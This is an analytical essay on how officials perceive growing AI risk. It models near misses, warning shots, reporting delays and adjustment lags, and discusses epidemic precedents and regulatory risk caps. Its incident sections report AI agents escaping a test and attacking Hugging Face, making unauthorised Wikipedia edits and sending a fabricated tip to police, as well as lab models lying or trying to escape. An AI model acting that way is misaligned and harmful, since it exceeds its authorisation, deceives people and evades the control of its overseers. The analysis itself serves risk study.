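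### Near misses that look like successes

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" for a good outcome that depended on chance, such as a bomb failing to go off because of a loose wire. It is better news when a working detector finds the bomb, since the detector may find the next one too.

Organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley (2008) in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They argue that managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this felt risk from the risk calculated from statistics. In one experiment, participants saw data on failures, but only some also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. This design can show whether describing near misses changes people's decisions when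 the failure data are the same.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015) later ran two experiments to find the reason, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. In the first, they asked people how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read about no near miss or about one with obvious damage. The harmless near miss made participants more optimistic, which partly accounted for their choices, but it didn't change their general willingness to take risks.

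A near miss can also make people more cautious. Tinsley and her co-authors found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about home evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. How an AI incident is first reported could therefore greatly affect how cautious people become, since the same event could be described as "the company contained the agent" or "the agent was an hour from the customer database."

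Dillon believes that near misses change how bad people expect a disaster to be, but mostly not how likely they think it is. If so, a survey of officials that collects only probabilities could miss the effect completely.

Much of this research relies on hypothetical scenarios, and a household deciding whether to leave home is quite unlike a legislature. Dillon also says nobody has settled what happens in a group when some members have had reassuring near misses and others frightening ones. I expect governments usually have this mix.

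### What five harmless near misses should teach

An observer who becomes calmer after several near misses may be reasoning correctly. Suppose each near miss has a 20 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe if the world is fragile, and a 1 percent chance if it is robust. The observer at first thinks the two kinds of world are equally likely, then sees five harmless near misses.

The chance of five harmless outcomes in a row is 0.80⁵, or about 33 percent, in the fragile world and 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, in the robust one. The probability of living in the fragile world is therefore

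0.33 / (0.33 + 0.95) = 0.26

or about 26 percent, down from 50. So far the calm is rational, since five narrow escapes really are more likely in a robust world.

But this observer has ignored how often near misses happen. Suppose they come at an average rate of 0.5 a month in the fragile world and 0.25 a month in the robust one, and the five came within ten months. The fragile world would produce five near misses in ten months on average, and the robust world only two and a half. If near misses arrive independently, exactly five are about 2.6 times as likely in the fragile world. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives

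(0.33 / 0.95) × 2.6 = 0.9

which is a probability of about 48 percent. The absence of catastrophe and the frequency of near misses almost cancel out, so the observer should be nearly as worried as at the start.

The difference has a large effect on the hazard an observer expects. The monthly hazard is 10 percent (0.5 × 0.20) in the fragile world and 0.25 percent in the robust world. An observer who puts the chance of the fragile world at 26 percent expects an average hazard of about 2.7 percent a month, while one who puts it at 48 percent expects about 4.9 percent.

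After a sixth harmless near miss within the same ten months, the observer who counts only the absence of catastrophe would lower their probability from 26 to 22 percent, while the one who also counts the frequency of near misses would raise theirs from 48 to 59 percent. If the ten months had passed with no near misses, the probability would have been only about 8 percent.

The calculation also assumes that near misses stay equally dangerous, which is doubtful for AI. The first five may have involved systems too weak to do much, so that each had only a 2 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe even in the fragile world. In that case, their harmless outcomes would provide almost no evidence about stronger systems. After accounting for how often near misses occur, the observer should assign the fragile world a probability of about 71 percent and would have reason to be more worried than before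 the first near miss.

Better reporting could weaken the case for worry. If companies in the robust world also reported 0.5 near misses a month because they had become better at noticing them, the frequency would no longer distinguish the two worlds, and with the original danger per near miss, the answer would return to 26 percent. A rising count of AI incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how closely companies were looking for them.

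### What an event needs to change minds

People who expect AI to frighten the world into caution often count on a warning shot. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern objects that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw about an event, so nobody can simply observe one. People would call an event that did serious harm a disaster, and anyone who wants to can call a harmless one a minor bug.

Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Everyone knew that it couldn't carry out the threats, so they were funny, and people shared memes about Sydney and set its words to music. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and by the time later models could imitate Sydney, the joke was old. Gwern thinks nobody could take such threats seriously anymore. That claim is probably too strong, but the example shows that people can stop heeding a warning sign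 while the systems producing it improve.

Observers can avoid some of this circularity by writing down in advance which event would alarm them and what they would do about it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI, have proposed criteria for an event that would lead to effective action:

- Likely: the event is plausible enough that it may actually happen.
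- Timely: it comes while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: people experience a shock instead of a gradual change.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Followed by backlash: it makes people want to restrain AI development instead of investing more in it.
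- Matched by an available response: a well-designed policy already exists, with people in a position to promote it.

Repetition makes incidents less sudden and surprising, and it may also weaken the impression they leave. That impression depends less on technical seriousness than one might expect. A 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but left little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

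Even an enormously harmful incident might not make decision-makers more cautious about AI. If someone used AI to help create a pandemic, investigators might never establish that AI had played a part. The public might also want more AI, to develop vaccines and watch for the next outbreak. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites the response to Covid-19. Some experts had long worried about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. According to the supplement, such research was still largely unrestricted as of August 2025, even though nobody had ruled out a leak as the cause of the pandemic.

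The supplement also gives the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but the United States responded this way because some officials already wanted to. A modest AI accident could similarly lead to drastic restrictions if politicians had a plan ready. This is a reason to treat the plans politicians already have as a separate variable in a forecast, since the same incident could have very different effects in two countries.

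MIRI's criteria come from argument and examples, and nobody has tested them against a full record of past policy changes. They also suit an organisation that wants action now, because the case for waiting is weaker if a warning shot is unlikely. The researchers themselves allow that several smaller events, together with shifts in public debate, might lead to effective rules without one perfect event.

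### The Lemoine effect

*The Lemoine Effect*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, describes another way early warnings can lead people to dismiss later ones. In 2022, people ridiculed Google engineer Blake Lemoine for claiming that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. *The Lemoine Effect* argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to make the concern reasonable, people have learned to treat it as foolish.

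This resembles false-alarm fatigue, except that the subject loses credibility along with the person who raised it. A senator who has forgotten Lemoine's name may still regard machine sentience as a silly topic, so a careful researcher who raises it ten years later may face the same ridicule.

The Lemoine effect is too strong as a claim about all alarms over AI. The supplement's other evidence is mostly a list of incidents that it says the world ignored, including laboratory cases in which models lied to researchers or tried to escape. It acknowledges that these systems were weak and that some of the experiments were contrived, which are good reasons for people to have stayed fairly calm. It would be a mistake to react the same way once the systems were stronger and the incidents were real.

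The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* predicted in August 2025 that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". Within a year, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and the press covered the incident for months.

### The incidents of 2026

Starting in July 2026, the public learned of a series of cases in which AI systems had acted against real websites and computers without permission. Some had happened months earlier. The best-documented cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic. If people were becoming habituated, later incidents should have drawn less coverage and weaker responses than similar earlier ones.

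Official responses mostly grew stronger after the summer, when officials had asked OpenAI to do little more than give a briefing and preserve records. By early October, according to the opinion newsletter AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission had opened a probe into OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI. Senators Hawley and Murphy, from opposite parties, had introduced an AI Agent Accountability Act. California sued OpenAI in November.

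This is evidence against rapid habituation among officials, though weaker than the sequence suggests. Investigations take months, so a lawsuit in November may reflect alarm from July. Officials could lose interest in new incidents while their lawyers keep working on old ones.

Coverage hadn't obviously faded by October either. AI Central said five incidents had landed in a single week, but one of them, the Hugging Face attack, had been public since July. New cases may have revived interest in old ones. Warnings from departing employees also reached a far larger audience in September than in February, the opposite of what simple habituation would produce.

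Polls show little sign of either fatigue or a surge of alarm. Even before the incidents, so few Americans named technology as the country's top problem in Gallup's polls that the share could hardly fall. AI was still well down Pew's list of election issues in October. These questions also cover far more than the incidents, so they can't show whether people cared less about the fifth incident than about the first.

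A better test would compare incidents of similar severity, using the number of news stories in the first week and the same poll question each time. The 2026 cases were too different for that, because their targets included an AI company, a government health portal and an online encyclopedia, and a new kind of target can restore a response that has weakened. If agents had broken into three similar companies in a row, a forecaster could learn more from the coverage of the third. The record so far gives no good reason to assume that each incident reduces concern about the next, but four or five months is too short to rule out a later decline.

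The newsletter AI Central considers each incident to have been minor. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website run for Philadelphia's police, but a spam filter caught it, and a person would have reviewed it anyway. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, said that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits but had not altered public-facing content or compromised any systems. In a different kind of case, an inexperienced teenage hiker needed rescuing near Vancouver after Claude invented a route down a mountain. The newsletter compares the coverage to that of plane crashes, because rare disasters make the news while the vast number of uneventful uses does not.

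That comparison is partly right. If incidents double while the use of agents quadruples, incidents per task halve, so each agent has become more reliable. This matters to a business deciding whether to use one, but the hazard to society depends on the total number of incidents, which has still doubled.

Minor damage can also be informative. The police department's filter and human review are real safeguards, so their success is some evidence that this tip line is robust. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would send false reports to an organisation without such checks. The Wikimedia case may have caused harm, since the foundation believes that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May of Wikidata, its public database.

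Judging the incidents one at a time also discards the information in their frequency, which raised the observer's estimate in the near-miss calculation from 26 percent to 48 percent. Counting them all together would be a mistake too, because an agent that breaks into a company provides a good deal more evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control than a bad hiking route, which provides almost none. A forecaster should sort the incidents by kind before counting them, and record for each one whether a safeguard or luck prevented worse harm.

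## Equations for perceived risk: delay, bias, noise and fading attention

A forecaster who thinks tests are weak, disclosures are late and officials are tired of incidents can put these beliefs into a model as numbers. They go in the observation equation, which turns true risk into perceived risk.

The equation uses three quantities. The true hazard in month t is λ(t). The reported hazard, r(t), is what a decision-maker would infer by taking the latest tests, disclosures and incidents at face value. The perceived hazard, p(t), is the figure the decision-maker believes and acts on.

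### Delay and bias

The simplest term is a fixed reporting delay of L months:

r(t) = λ(t − L)

If L is two months, a report that arrives in June describes the hazard in April. If the hazard doubles every four months, its April level is 71 percent of its June level.

Reports can also be consistently too low or too high, because of weak elicitation or faulty benchmarks, for example. A bias factor b represents this:

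r(t) = b × λ(t − L)

A b of 0.5 means the reports show half the hazard, and a b above 1 means they exaggerate it. Tests that show half of a system's ability don't necessarily show half of its hazard. Hazard may rise faster or slower than ability, so the forecaster has to choose b for hazard.

Delay and bias need separate terms because they behave differently once the danger stops growing. *Perception is more than time delays* notes that many computer simulations of organisations represent perception only as a delay, so the perceived value may eventually reach the true value if the latter stops changing. Some psychological biases prevent people from ever perceiving the true value. If a hazard levels off at 0.4 percent a month, reports with a two-month delay are correct two months later, but reports with a b of 0.5 show 0.2 percent for as long as the bias lasts.

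### Gradual adjustment

People rarely accept a new figure in full on the day it arrives. They wait to see whether it holds up, or they don't get round to reading it. The usual way to model this is

dp/dt = (r − p)/T

where dp/dt is the speed at which perceived hazard changes and T is the adjustment time in months. The further perceived hazard is from the reported hazard, the faster it moves. If the reported hazard jumps to a new level and stays there, someone with a T of six months covers 15 percent of the distance in the first month, 63 percent in six months and 86 percent in a year.

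If the reported hazard keeps growing, perceived hazard never catches up. Let r grow exponentially at rate g, so that it doubles every (ln 2)/g months. (This g is a growth rate, unlike the g in the delay formula for weak tests.) After a while, p settles at a constant fraction c of r. Since p = c × r, it also grows at rate g, so dp/dt = g × c × r. Putting this into the adjustment equation gives

g × c × r = (r − c × r)/T

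and therefore

c = 1/(1 + gT)

With a doubling time of four months, g is about 0.173 per month. If T is six months, gT is 1.04 and perceived hazard stays at 49 percent of reported hazard, which is the level reported 4.1 months earlier. The lag is shorter than T because the most recent reports also show the highest hazard. With slower growth, the lag gets closer to six months, but each month of lag adds less to the gap between perceived and reported hazard.

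Under the same equation, people overrate a shrinking danger. If the reported hazard halves every eight months and T is still six months, perceived hazard settles at about twice the reported level. T may also differ between rising and falling risk. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, a study of COVID-19 models, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) use a separate adjustment time for each, because people may take precautions faster than they drop them.

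A moving average is a common alternative. *Impact of opinion dynamics on recurrent pandemic waves* averages the infections reported over a fixed number of recent days, and its simulated people keep their distance once the risk they infer from that average reaches a threshold. For a signal that doubles every four months, a six-month moving average is 62 percent of the current value, compared with 49 percent under gradual adjustment. The moving average gives no weight to reports older than six months, while gradual adjustment still gives them a little.

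### How Bayesian updating differs

A Bayesian observer compares how likely a new report would be if the hazard were high with how likely it would be if the hazard were low, and updates their belief accordingly. A very reliable report can change that belief completely in a day, while an uninformative one shouldn't change it at all. Someone who adjusts gradually moves the same fraction of the way toward each report, however reliable it is.

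An official might put the hazard at 0.02 percent a month when a sound report puts it at 0.2 percent. If the threshold for acting is 0.1 percent, a Bayesian official who trusts the report acts at once. An official who adjusts gradually, with a T of six months, takes three and a half months to reach the threshold, even if every later report confirms the figure.

The two methods agree in one special case, when the hazard wanders up and down without a trend and equally noisy reports arrive at regular intervals. A Bayesian then ends up moving a constant fraction of the way toward each new report. If the hazard rises steadily, a Bayesian who recognised the trend would project it forward and needn't lag at all. Gradual adjusters lag because they ignore the trend, though they could in principle notice that their last ten estimates were all too low.

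Bayesian updating doesn't remove bias by itself. An observer who believes the tests show the whole hazard when they show half will only become more certain of the wrong answer as results accumulate. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) treats the risk from a deployed AI system as a hidden quantity that monitoring software infers from surprising behaviour. Its mathematical results on detection delay and false alarms hold under stated assumptions. The design could help a regulator only with systems the regulator can monitor. It is also a proposed method for updating risk estimates, so it gives no evidence of how people update theirs.

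Surveys of professional economic forecasters give some idea of how slowly even experts update their beliefs. *Information Rigidity* cites estimates of 4 months for a European survey and 6 to 7 months for an American one. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, found that forecasters' errors took roughly six months to a year to shrink by half after an economic shock. That corresponds to a T of about 9 to 17 months in the adjustment equation.

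Economists explain the delay in two ways. Updating may take time and effort, so people do it only occasionally, or people may have a limited ability to make sense of noisy information. T may also vary. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found evidence that how people form expectations depends on conditions, so a crisis could speed it up. But evidence about AI, unlike inflation figures, doesn't come out regularly in a standard form. I expect most legislators to need more than six months to take in a technical report on AI, unless something frightening has just happened.

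### Noise and fading attention

Even unbiased reports contain random errors. A test may happen to include unusually easy tasks, or three incidents may become public in the same week. The model can multiply each report by a random factor that is sometimes above 1 and sometimes below:

r(t) = b × λ(t − L) × e^ε(t)

where ε(t) is a random number centred on zero.

The last term is a weight, w, for the attention people give to reports:

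dp/dt = w × (r − p)/T

The weight w is 1 at full attention and falls as similar reports repeat. If each report reduces w by a tenth, w is 0.53 after six reports, which has the same effect as raising T from 6 months to more than 11. If w falls to zero, perceived hazard stops changing, whatever the reports show. The weight can recover when a new kind of incident attracts attention.

This weight is for people who stop reading the reports. Habituation in people who still read and believe them belongs in the response function.

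Concern can also drain away while the evidence keeps coming. Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, give awareness of a disease its own equation:

dA/dt = ρ × I × (1 − A) − ω × A

A is awareness on a scale from 0 to 1, and I is the share of people infected. ρ is how strongly infections raise awareness, and ω is the rate at which fatigue reduces it. At the baseline values of 0.5 for ρ and 0.01 a day for ω, with a steady 2 percent of people infected, awareness settles at 0.5. If ω doubles, awareness settles at 0.33, even though the disease is just as common.

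Strict rules may wear people out faster. *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions* analysed data on people's movements and found that adherence fell over time, about twice as fast under the strictest rules. A forecaster who expects AI companies or governments to tire of caution should therefore consider both how much that caution burdens them and how many warnings they have heard.

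### A worked case

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. True hazard doubles every four months, tests show half of it, reports arrive two months late, and the decision-maker's adjustment time is six months. The example leaves out noise and fading attention.

Perceived hazard as a share of true hazard is then

0.50 × 0.71 × 0.49 = 0.17

Bias, reporting delay and gradual adjustment together reduce perceived hazard to 17 percent of true hazard, and this percentage stays constant as both grow. The decision-maker is about 10 months behind. Bias accounts for 4 of those months, the reporting delay for 2 and gradual adjustment for 4.1.

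Suppose a government will impose strict controls once it believes the hazard has reached 0.1 percent a month. By then, the true hazard is about 0.58 percent a month.

The accumulated risk by then is also larger. When a hazard has grown exponentially for a long time, its cumulative total is the current hazard divided by the growth rate g. With a four-month doubling time, this equals about 5.8 months at the current level. The cumulative hazard at the late trigger is therefore about 0.033, or about a 3.3 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened. A government that saw the true hazard would have acted when that chance was 0.6 percent.

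These probabilities assume that controls work fully on the day the government decides on them. If controls took another four months to work fully, the true hazard would double again and the accumulated risk by then would be 6.4 percent.

The same perception gap is much more dangerous when the threshold is higher. If the assessors enforcing Gan's cap of about 1 percent a month had the perception gap in this example, the true hazard would be 5.8 percent a month when they thought a company had reached the cap. The chance of a catastrophe by then would be about 28 percent, compared with under 6 percent if they saw the hazard correctly.

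### Which term matters most

| Change to the worked case | Perceived as a share of true hazard | Months late | True monthly hazard at the trigger | Risk already run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 10.1 | 0.58% | 3.3% |
| Tests show all of the hazard | 35% | 6.1 | 0.29% | 1.7% |
| Tests show a quarter of it | 9% | 14.1 | 1.15% | 6.4% |
| No reporting delay | 25% | 8.1 | 0.41% | 2.3% |
| Reporting delay of 4 months | 12% | 12.1 | 0.82% | 4.6% |
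| Instant adjustment | 35% | 6.0 | 0.28% | 1.6% |
| Adjustment time of 12 months | 11% | 12.5 | 0.87% | 4.9% |
| Attention weight of 0.53 | 12% | 12.3 | 0.84% | 4.7% |
| Hazard doubles every 2 months | 8% | 7.2 | 1.23% | 3.5% |
| Hazard doubles every 8 months | 28% | 14.8 | 0.36% | 4.1% |

Perfect tests and instant adjustment would each cut the risk already run by roughly half. Ending the reporting delay would help less, because the delay was only two months. Among the changes that make matters worse, tests that show only a quarter of the hazard have the largest effect.

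Whether incomplete tests or slow adjustment hides more of the hazard depends on how fast the hazard grows. Tests that show half of the hazard do so at any growth rate, but slow adjustment hides more when growth is faster. With a T of six months, adjustment hides more than half of the reported hazard only if the doubling time is under about 4.2 months. How quickly officials change their minds therefore matters more than the quality of the tests when a forecast has fast growth, and less when growth is slow.

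Changing the doubling time barely affects the risk already run. When the hazard doubles every two months instead of every eight, it is higher at the trigger, but it has been building up for less time and the government is fewer months late. With perfect perception, the risk already run would have been 0.3 percent for two-month doubling and 1.1 percent for eight-month doubling, so the perception gap adds about 3 percentage points in both cases.

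Exaggerated reports could make up for some of the lateness. With the two-month delay and six-month adjustment time unchanged, reports that put the hazard at twice its true level would still leave the government about two months late. They would have to put it at 2.9 times its true level to cancel the other terms exactly. This does little to justify exaggeration, because the same reports would greatly overstate a hazard that had stopped growing.

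### False alarms and confirmation

Noise can trigger action early, because a single report that is too high is enough. If a government with the same biased tests and two-month delay acted on the raw monthly report instead of adjusting gradually, it would act six months late without noise. Suppose instead that about two-thirds of reports fall between half and double the noise-free figure, with errors independent from month to month. There is then an even chance that some report crosses the threshold at least three months sooner, by the time true hazard is about 0.17 percent a month.

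However, noise would make the government react the same way to a hazard that wasn't growing. If the reports would otherwise stay at a quarter of the threshold, noise would give each one a 2.3 percent chance of crossing it. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 75 percent.

Requiring two high reports in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 3 percent. But when the danger is growing, it would also delay the typical trigger by about four months, long enough for the true hazard to double.

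Confirmation works this well only if the errors are independent. If a faulty benchmark produced the high figure in May, the same benchmark will probably produce another in June. A different test would be a better check.

Gradual adjustment also filters out noise, since p depends on many months of reports. If the errors are independent and about the same size each month, a T of six months shrinks them to about 29 percent, and a T of three months to about 41 percent. Slow institutions therefore have fewer false alarms, which is an advantage when the danger isn't growing, but when it is growing quickly, the same slowness makes their perceived risk fall behind the actual risk.

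### Caution that removes its own evidence

Successful caution can look unnecessary. Suppose controls cut the monthly hazard from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and a year passes without a catastrophe. One official credits the controls. Another says the hazard was only 0.1 percent before the controls, which cut it to 0.01 percent. A quiet year was almost equally likely under either account, so it does little to settle the argument. If the government sides with the second official and lifts the controls, but the first was right, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is 11 percent.

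The problem gets worse if AI systems keep improving while the controls are in place. Suppose that, in the worked case, the controls suppress both the hazard and the incidents that reveal it, and the government lifts them when perceived hazard falls to half the threshold. Perceived hazard rises for another two months while old reports come in, then takes a little over six months to fall to 0.05 percent a month. Meanwhile, the hazard that the controls are holding back quadruples. When the controls end, true hazard is 2.4 percent a month, nearly 50 times what the government believes.

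New reports would alarm the government again within about two and a half months. But in that time the world would have run a further 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe, about twice the risk it had run before the controls first came in.

This example uses extreme assumptions, since real controls would leave some evidence and a sensible government would remember why it imposed them. The size of the remaining effect depends on what the government watches. Incidents become rarer when safeguards work, but tests of a system with its safeguards switched off would still show its growing ability. A record of blocked attempts would also help the government tell working controls from unnecessary ones. A forecaster could model this with two reported signals, one for the hazard that remains under the controls and one for the hazard without them.

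### The precedent from epidemics

Epidemics provide a better-tested case of people reacting to a danger they see late. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled people who avoid contact when many are dying and relax when few are. They divided the usual rate of infection by

1 + (δ/δc)^k

where δ is the current death rate, δc is the death rate at which people halve transmission, and k is how sharply they respond around that level.

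A standard epidemic without such reactions has one peak and then declines because too few people are left to infect. In this model, deaths rise and then stay near a plateau at

δc × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

where R₀ is the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune or careful. Take a population of 10 million, an R₀ of 3 and a δc of 50 deaths a day. The plateau is then 100 deaths a day if k is 1, and about 71 if k is 2. Deaths can remain at this level for a long time while most people have never been infected. When fewer die, people relax and infections rise again.

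Delay turns the plateau into waves. Weitz and his co-authors varied the average time between a patient's admission to hospital and death from 7 to 28 days. Longer delays produced larger swings, because people were reacting to infections from weeks earlier. *Resilience management during large-scale epidemic outbreaks* (2017) found a similar pattern in a different model, where a false sense of security led people to resume normal behaviour and often caused further peaks. In one example, more precaution made the outbreak last longer because it produced several peaks.

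Weitz and colleagues then tested the model of reactions to deaths against deaths and phone-based movement data from 17 American states in the spring of 2020. The model predicted that people would stay cautious until deaths had peaked, but in nearly all the states they began moving around more before the peak. Adding fatigue to the model could reproduce this, though the researchers offered that version only as a proof of concept. It also needed lasting changes in behaviour, such as mask wearing, to match the single peak in deaths in most states. The data therefore support including a term for fading attention, but they don't show that fatigue caused the early rise in movement.

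Forecasts provide a separate test. Rahmandad and colleagues examined 61 models' forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths, then built a very simple model of their own. In it, people respond to perceived risk, which follows the death rate through the same kind of gradual adjustment as p. The model beat the median forecast, and it ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the reaction to perceived risk, it did much worse than the median. The researchers built the model afterwards and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped. Their test also ends before new variants and mass vaccination changed conditions.

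The opposite error is to leave out people's reactions altogether. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* found that many transmission-based models substantially overestimated the spread of COVID-19, probably because people and governments changed their behaviour as the pandemic got worse. A forecast of AI catastrophe that ignored caution could be too pessimistic for the same reason.

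Waves can occur without delayed perception. Epidemics can rise and fall without any change in behaviour, as immunity builds up and new susceptible people replace those who have recovered. In the baseline version of Mohammed and Alsammani's model, awareness only made these natural waves longer and slower to die out. With other settings, awareness produced cycles that never ended, even though the model had no reporting delay. These cycles arose because people who had withdrawn from contact took time to return. This result is purely theoretical and assumes an artificially fast supply of new susceptible people. But AI controls also take time to introduce and remove, so they could produce waves even if perception were instant.

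The epidemic precedent is less reassuring for AI because the danger is harder to measure. In an epidemic, governments can count deaths, though imperfectly. Rahmandad, Lim and Sterman (2021), in *Behavioral dynamics of COVID‐19*, estimated that by December 2020, 92 countries had had 7 times as many cases as the official count and 1.44 times as many deaths. An irreversible AI catastrophe can happen only once, so beforehand people have to infer the hazard from tests and smaller incidents, and nobody knows by what factor to correct those estimates.

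The other difference is that a virus's R₀ stays roughly constant in the simple models, which is why caution can hold deaths on a plateau. If AI systems keep improving, the danger that caution has to hold back keeps growing. Under the same response rule, a hazard that would double every four months without caution still doubles every eight months once caution is strong if k is 1, and every twelve if k is 2. The hazard keeps rising even as people grow steadily more careful, because in this model only a higher perceived hazard makes them take more care.

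## What published models of AI risk assume decision-makers can see

Economists and forecasters who model AI risk make very different assumptions about what decision-makers can see. In some models, regulators or companies know exactly how great the danger is. In others, they start out ignorant and learn, overestimate the danger, or watch a rival's computers instead of the danger. The harm caused by a gap between perceived and actual danger differs from model to model.

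### A ceiling on a hazard that assessors can measure

The AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier* (August 2026) lists four ways for a government to slow a leading AI company. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* studies these and some variants, and sets out what a regulator would have to observe to enforce each one.

| Rule | The AI Futures Project's example | What the regulator must observe |
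|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers for a time | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power, and what it publishes |
| Lag on research models | The company's AI research uses models at least nine months old | Which model does the research |
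| Risk cap | 1% a month per company | The hazard itself |

Only the risk cap requires anyone to measure danger. The others need inspectors who can tell what a company's computers are doing, which can also be hard because safety research can be difficult to distinguish from research that makes models more capable.

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below a ceiling and to delay no advance in AI by more than a year. A year is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard, which nobody knows. In Gan's baseline, which is fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

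If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as this baseline, no rule lets a company keep both promises. At 69 percent or more, a company can keep both by doing only safety research for a year and then following its original development path a year late. Computing power grows during that year, so the company can repeat the path with a smaller share of it and put the rest into safety.

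All of this assumes that the assessors know the hazard. Gan acknowledges that the paper idealises its measurement and doesn't test what happens when the assessors are wrong, but the paper's equations are detailed enough for someone to run that test.

The test uses Gan's scenario, in which development takes 18 months at full speed. The ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. A company that reaches it slows down and shifts to safety research. If the assessors see only half the hazard, they hold development at what they believe is the ceiling, but the true hazard is twice that ceiling. The table gives approximate results from Gan's equations, assuming baseline productivity for safety research.

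| What the assessors see | Month when the ceiling first slows development | Month when development finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | – | 18 | 75% |
| The true hazard | 13.1 | 30 | 64% |
| Half of it | 14.9 | 27 | 78% |
| Twice as much | 10.6 | 33 | 48% |

When assessors see half of the hazard, the ceiling does slightly worse than no ceiling. It takes effect less than two months late, but the hazard doubles in that time, and the chance that the catastrophe has already happened rises from 18 to 28 percent. The companies then spend a year with dangerous models in use, at a true hazard of almost 0.1 a month, while they do safety research that would have given much more protection if done earlier. At full speed, they would have got through this period in about three months.

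The comparison makes full speed look better than it should, because the scenario assumes that the danger ends when development finishes. If the final systems stayed dangerous, the extra safety research would keep reducing risk and the slow path would look better. But the ceiling becomes much less useful under either assumption. Accurate reports that arrived 1.8 months late would delay the first slowdown as much as reports that showed only half of the hazard.

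In this scenario, assessors who overestimate the hazard by a factor of two make the world safer, but development finishes about 15 months late instead of 12, so a rival might overtake the leader.

Underestimating the hazard also leads the regulator to plan badly. If the regulator sees only half of the hazard, the minimum productivity that safety research seems to need falls from 57 percent of the baseline to about 47 percent. If the actual productivity were 50 percent, the regulator would think it might be possible to keep both promises, when no rule would allow it.

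A rule that does not depend on the hazard avoids these errors once it is in force. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause that starts in the second month and moves research computing to safety work leaves a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, however badly anyone measures the danger. But it is difficult to get a government to adopt the rule that early, when the hazard is only about half a percent a month and there is little to alarm anyone.

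Fixed rules can also increase risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's version, because they keep dangerous models in use for longer. The lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points. All these numbers come from one set of judgments about a hypothetical period, so they are better evidence of how the rules differ than of how dangerous AI is.

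### Companies that know the danger and race anyway

Decision-makers who see the danger correctly may still not be cautious. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that know the hazard exactly. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would destroy what all three stand to gain. Each company counts only its own share of that loss, and going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

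In the paper's illustrative scenario, the dangerous period lasts 18 months for the three companies, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent.

A perception gap would make this race worse. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Companies that saw half of the hazard would value that month half as much, so they would want to go faster. But correcting their view would only return them to the original race. Since companies would race even if they saw the full hazard, a forecaster can't conclude from the race alone that they underrate the danger.

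Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits in September 2026. Audits may well reveal dangers that companies would have missed, and Gan accepts that they can lower risk through safety work. But the accord doesn't limit speed, and in the model it doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

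In other models, decision-makers lack information about a competitor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. According to Gan, perpetual racing is sustained when risk is low but ruled out when it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Two firms could agree completely about the danger and still fail to hold back, because neither could be sure the other was holding back.

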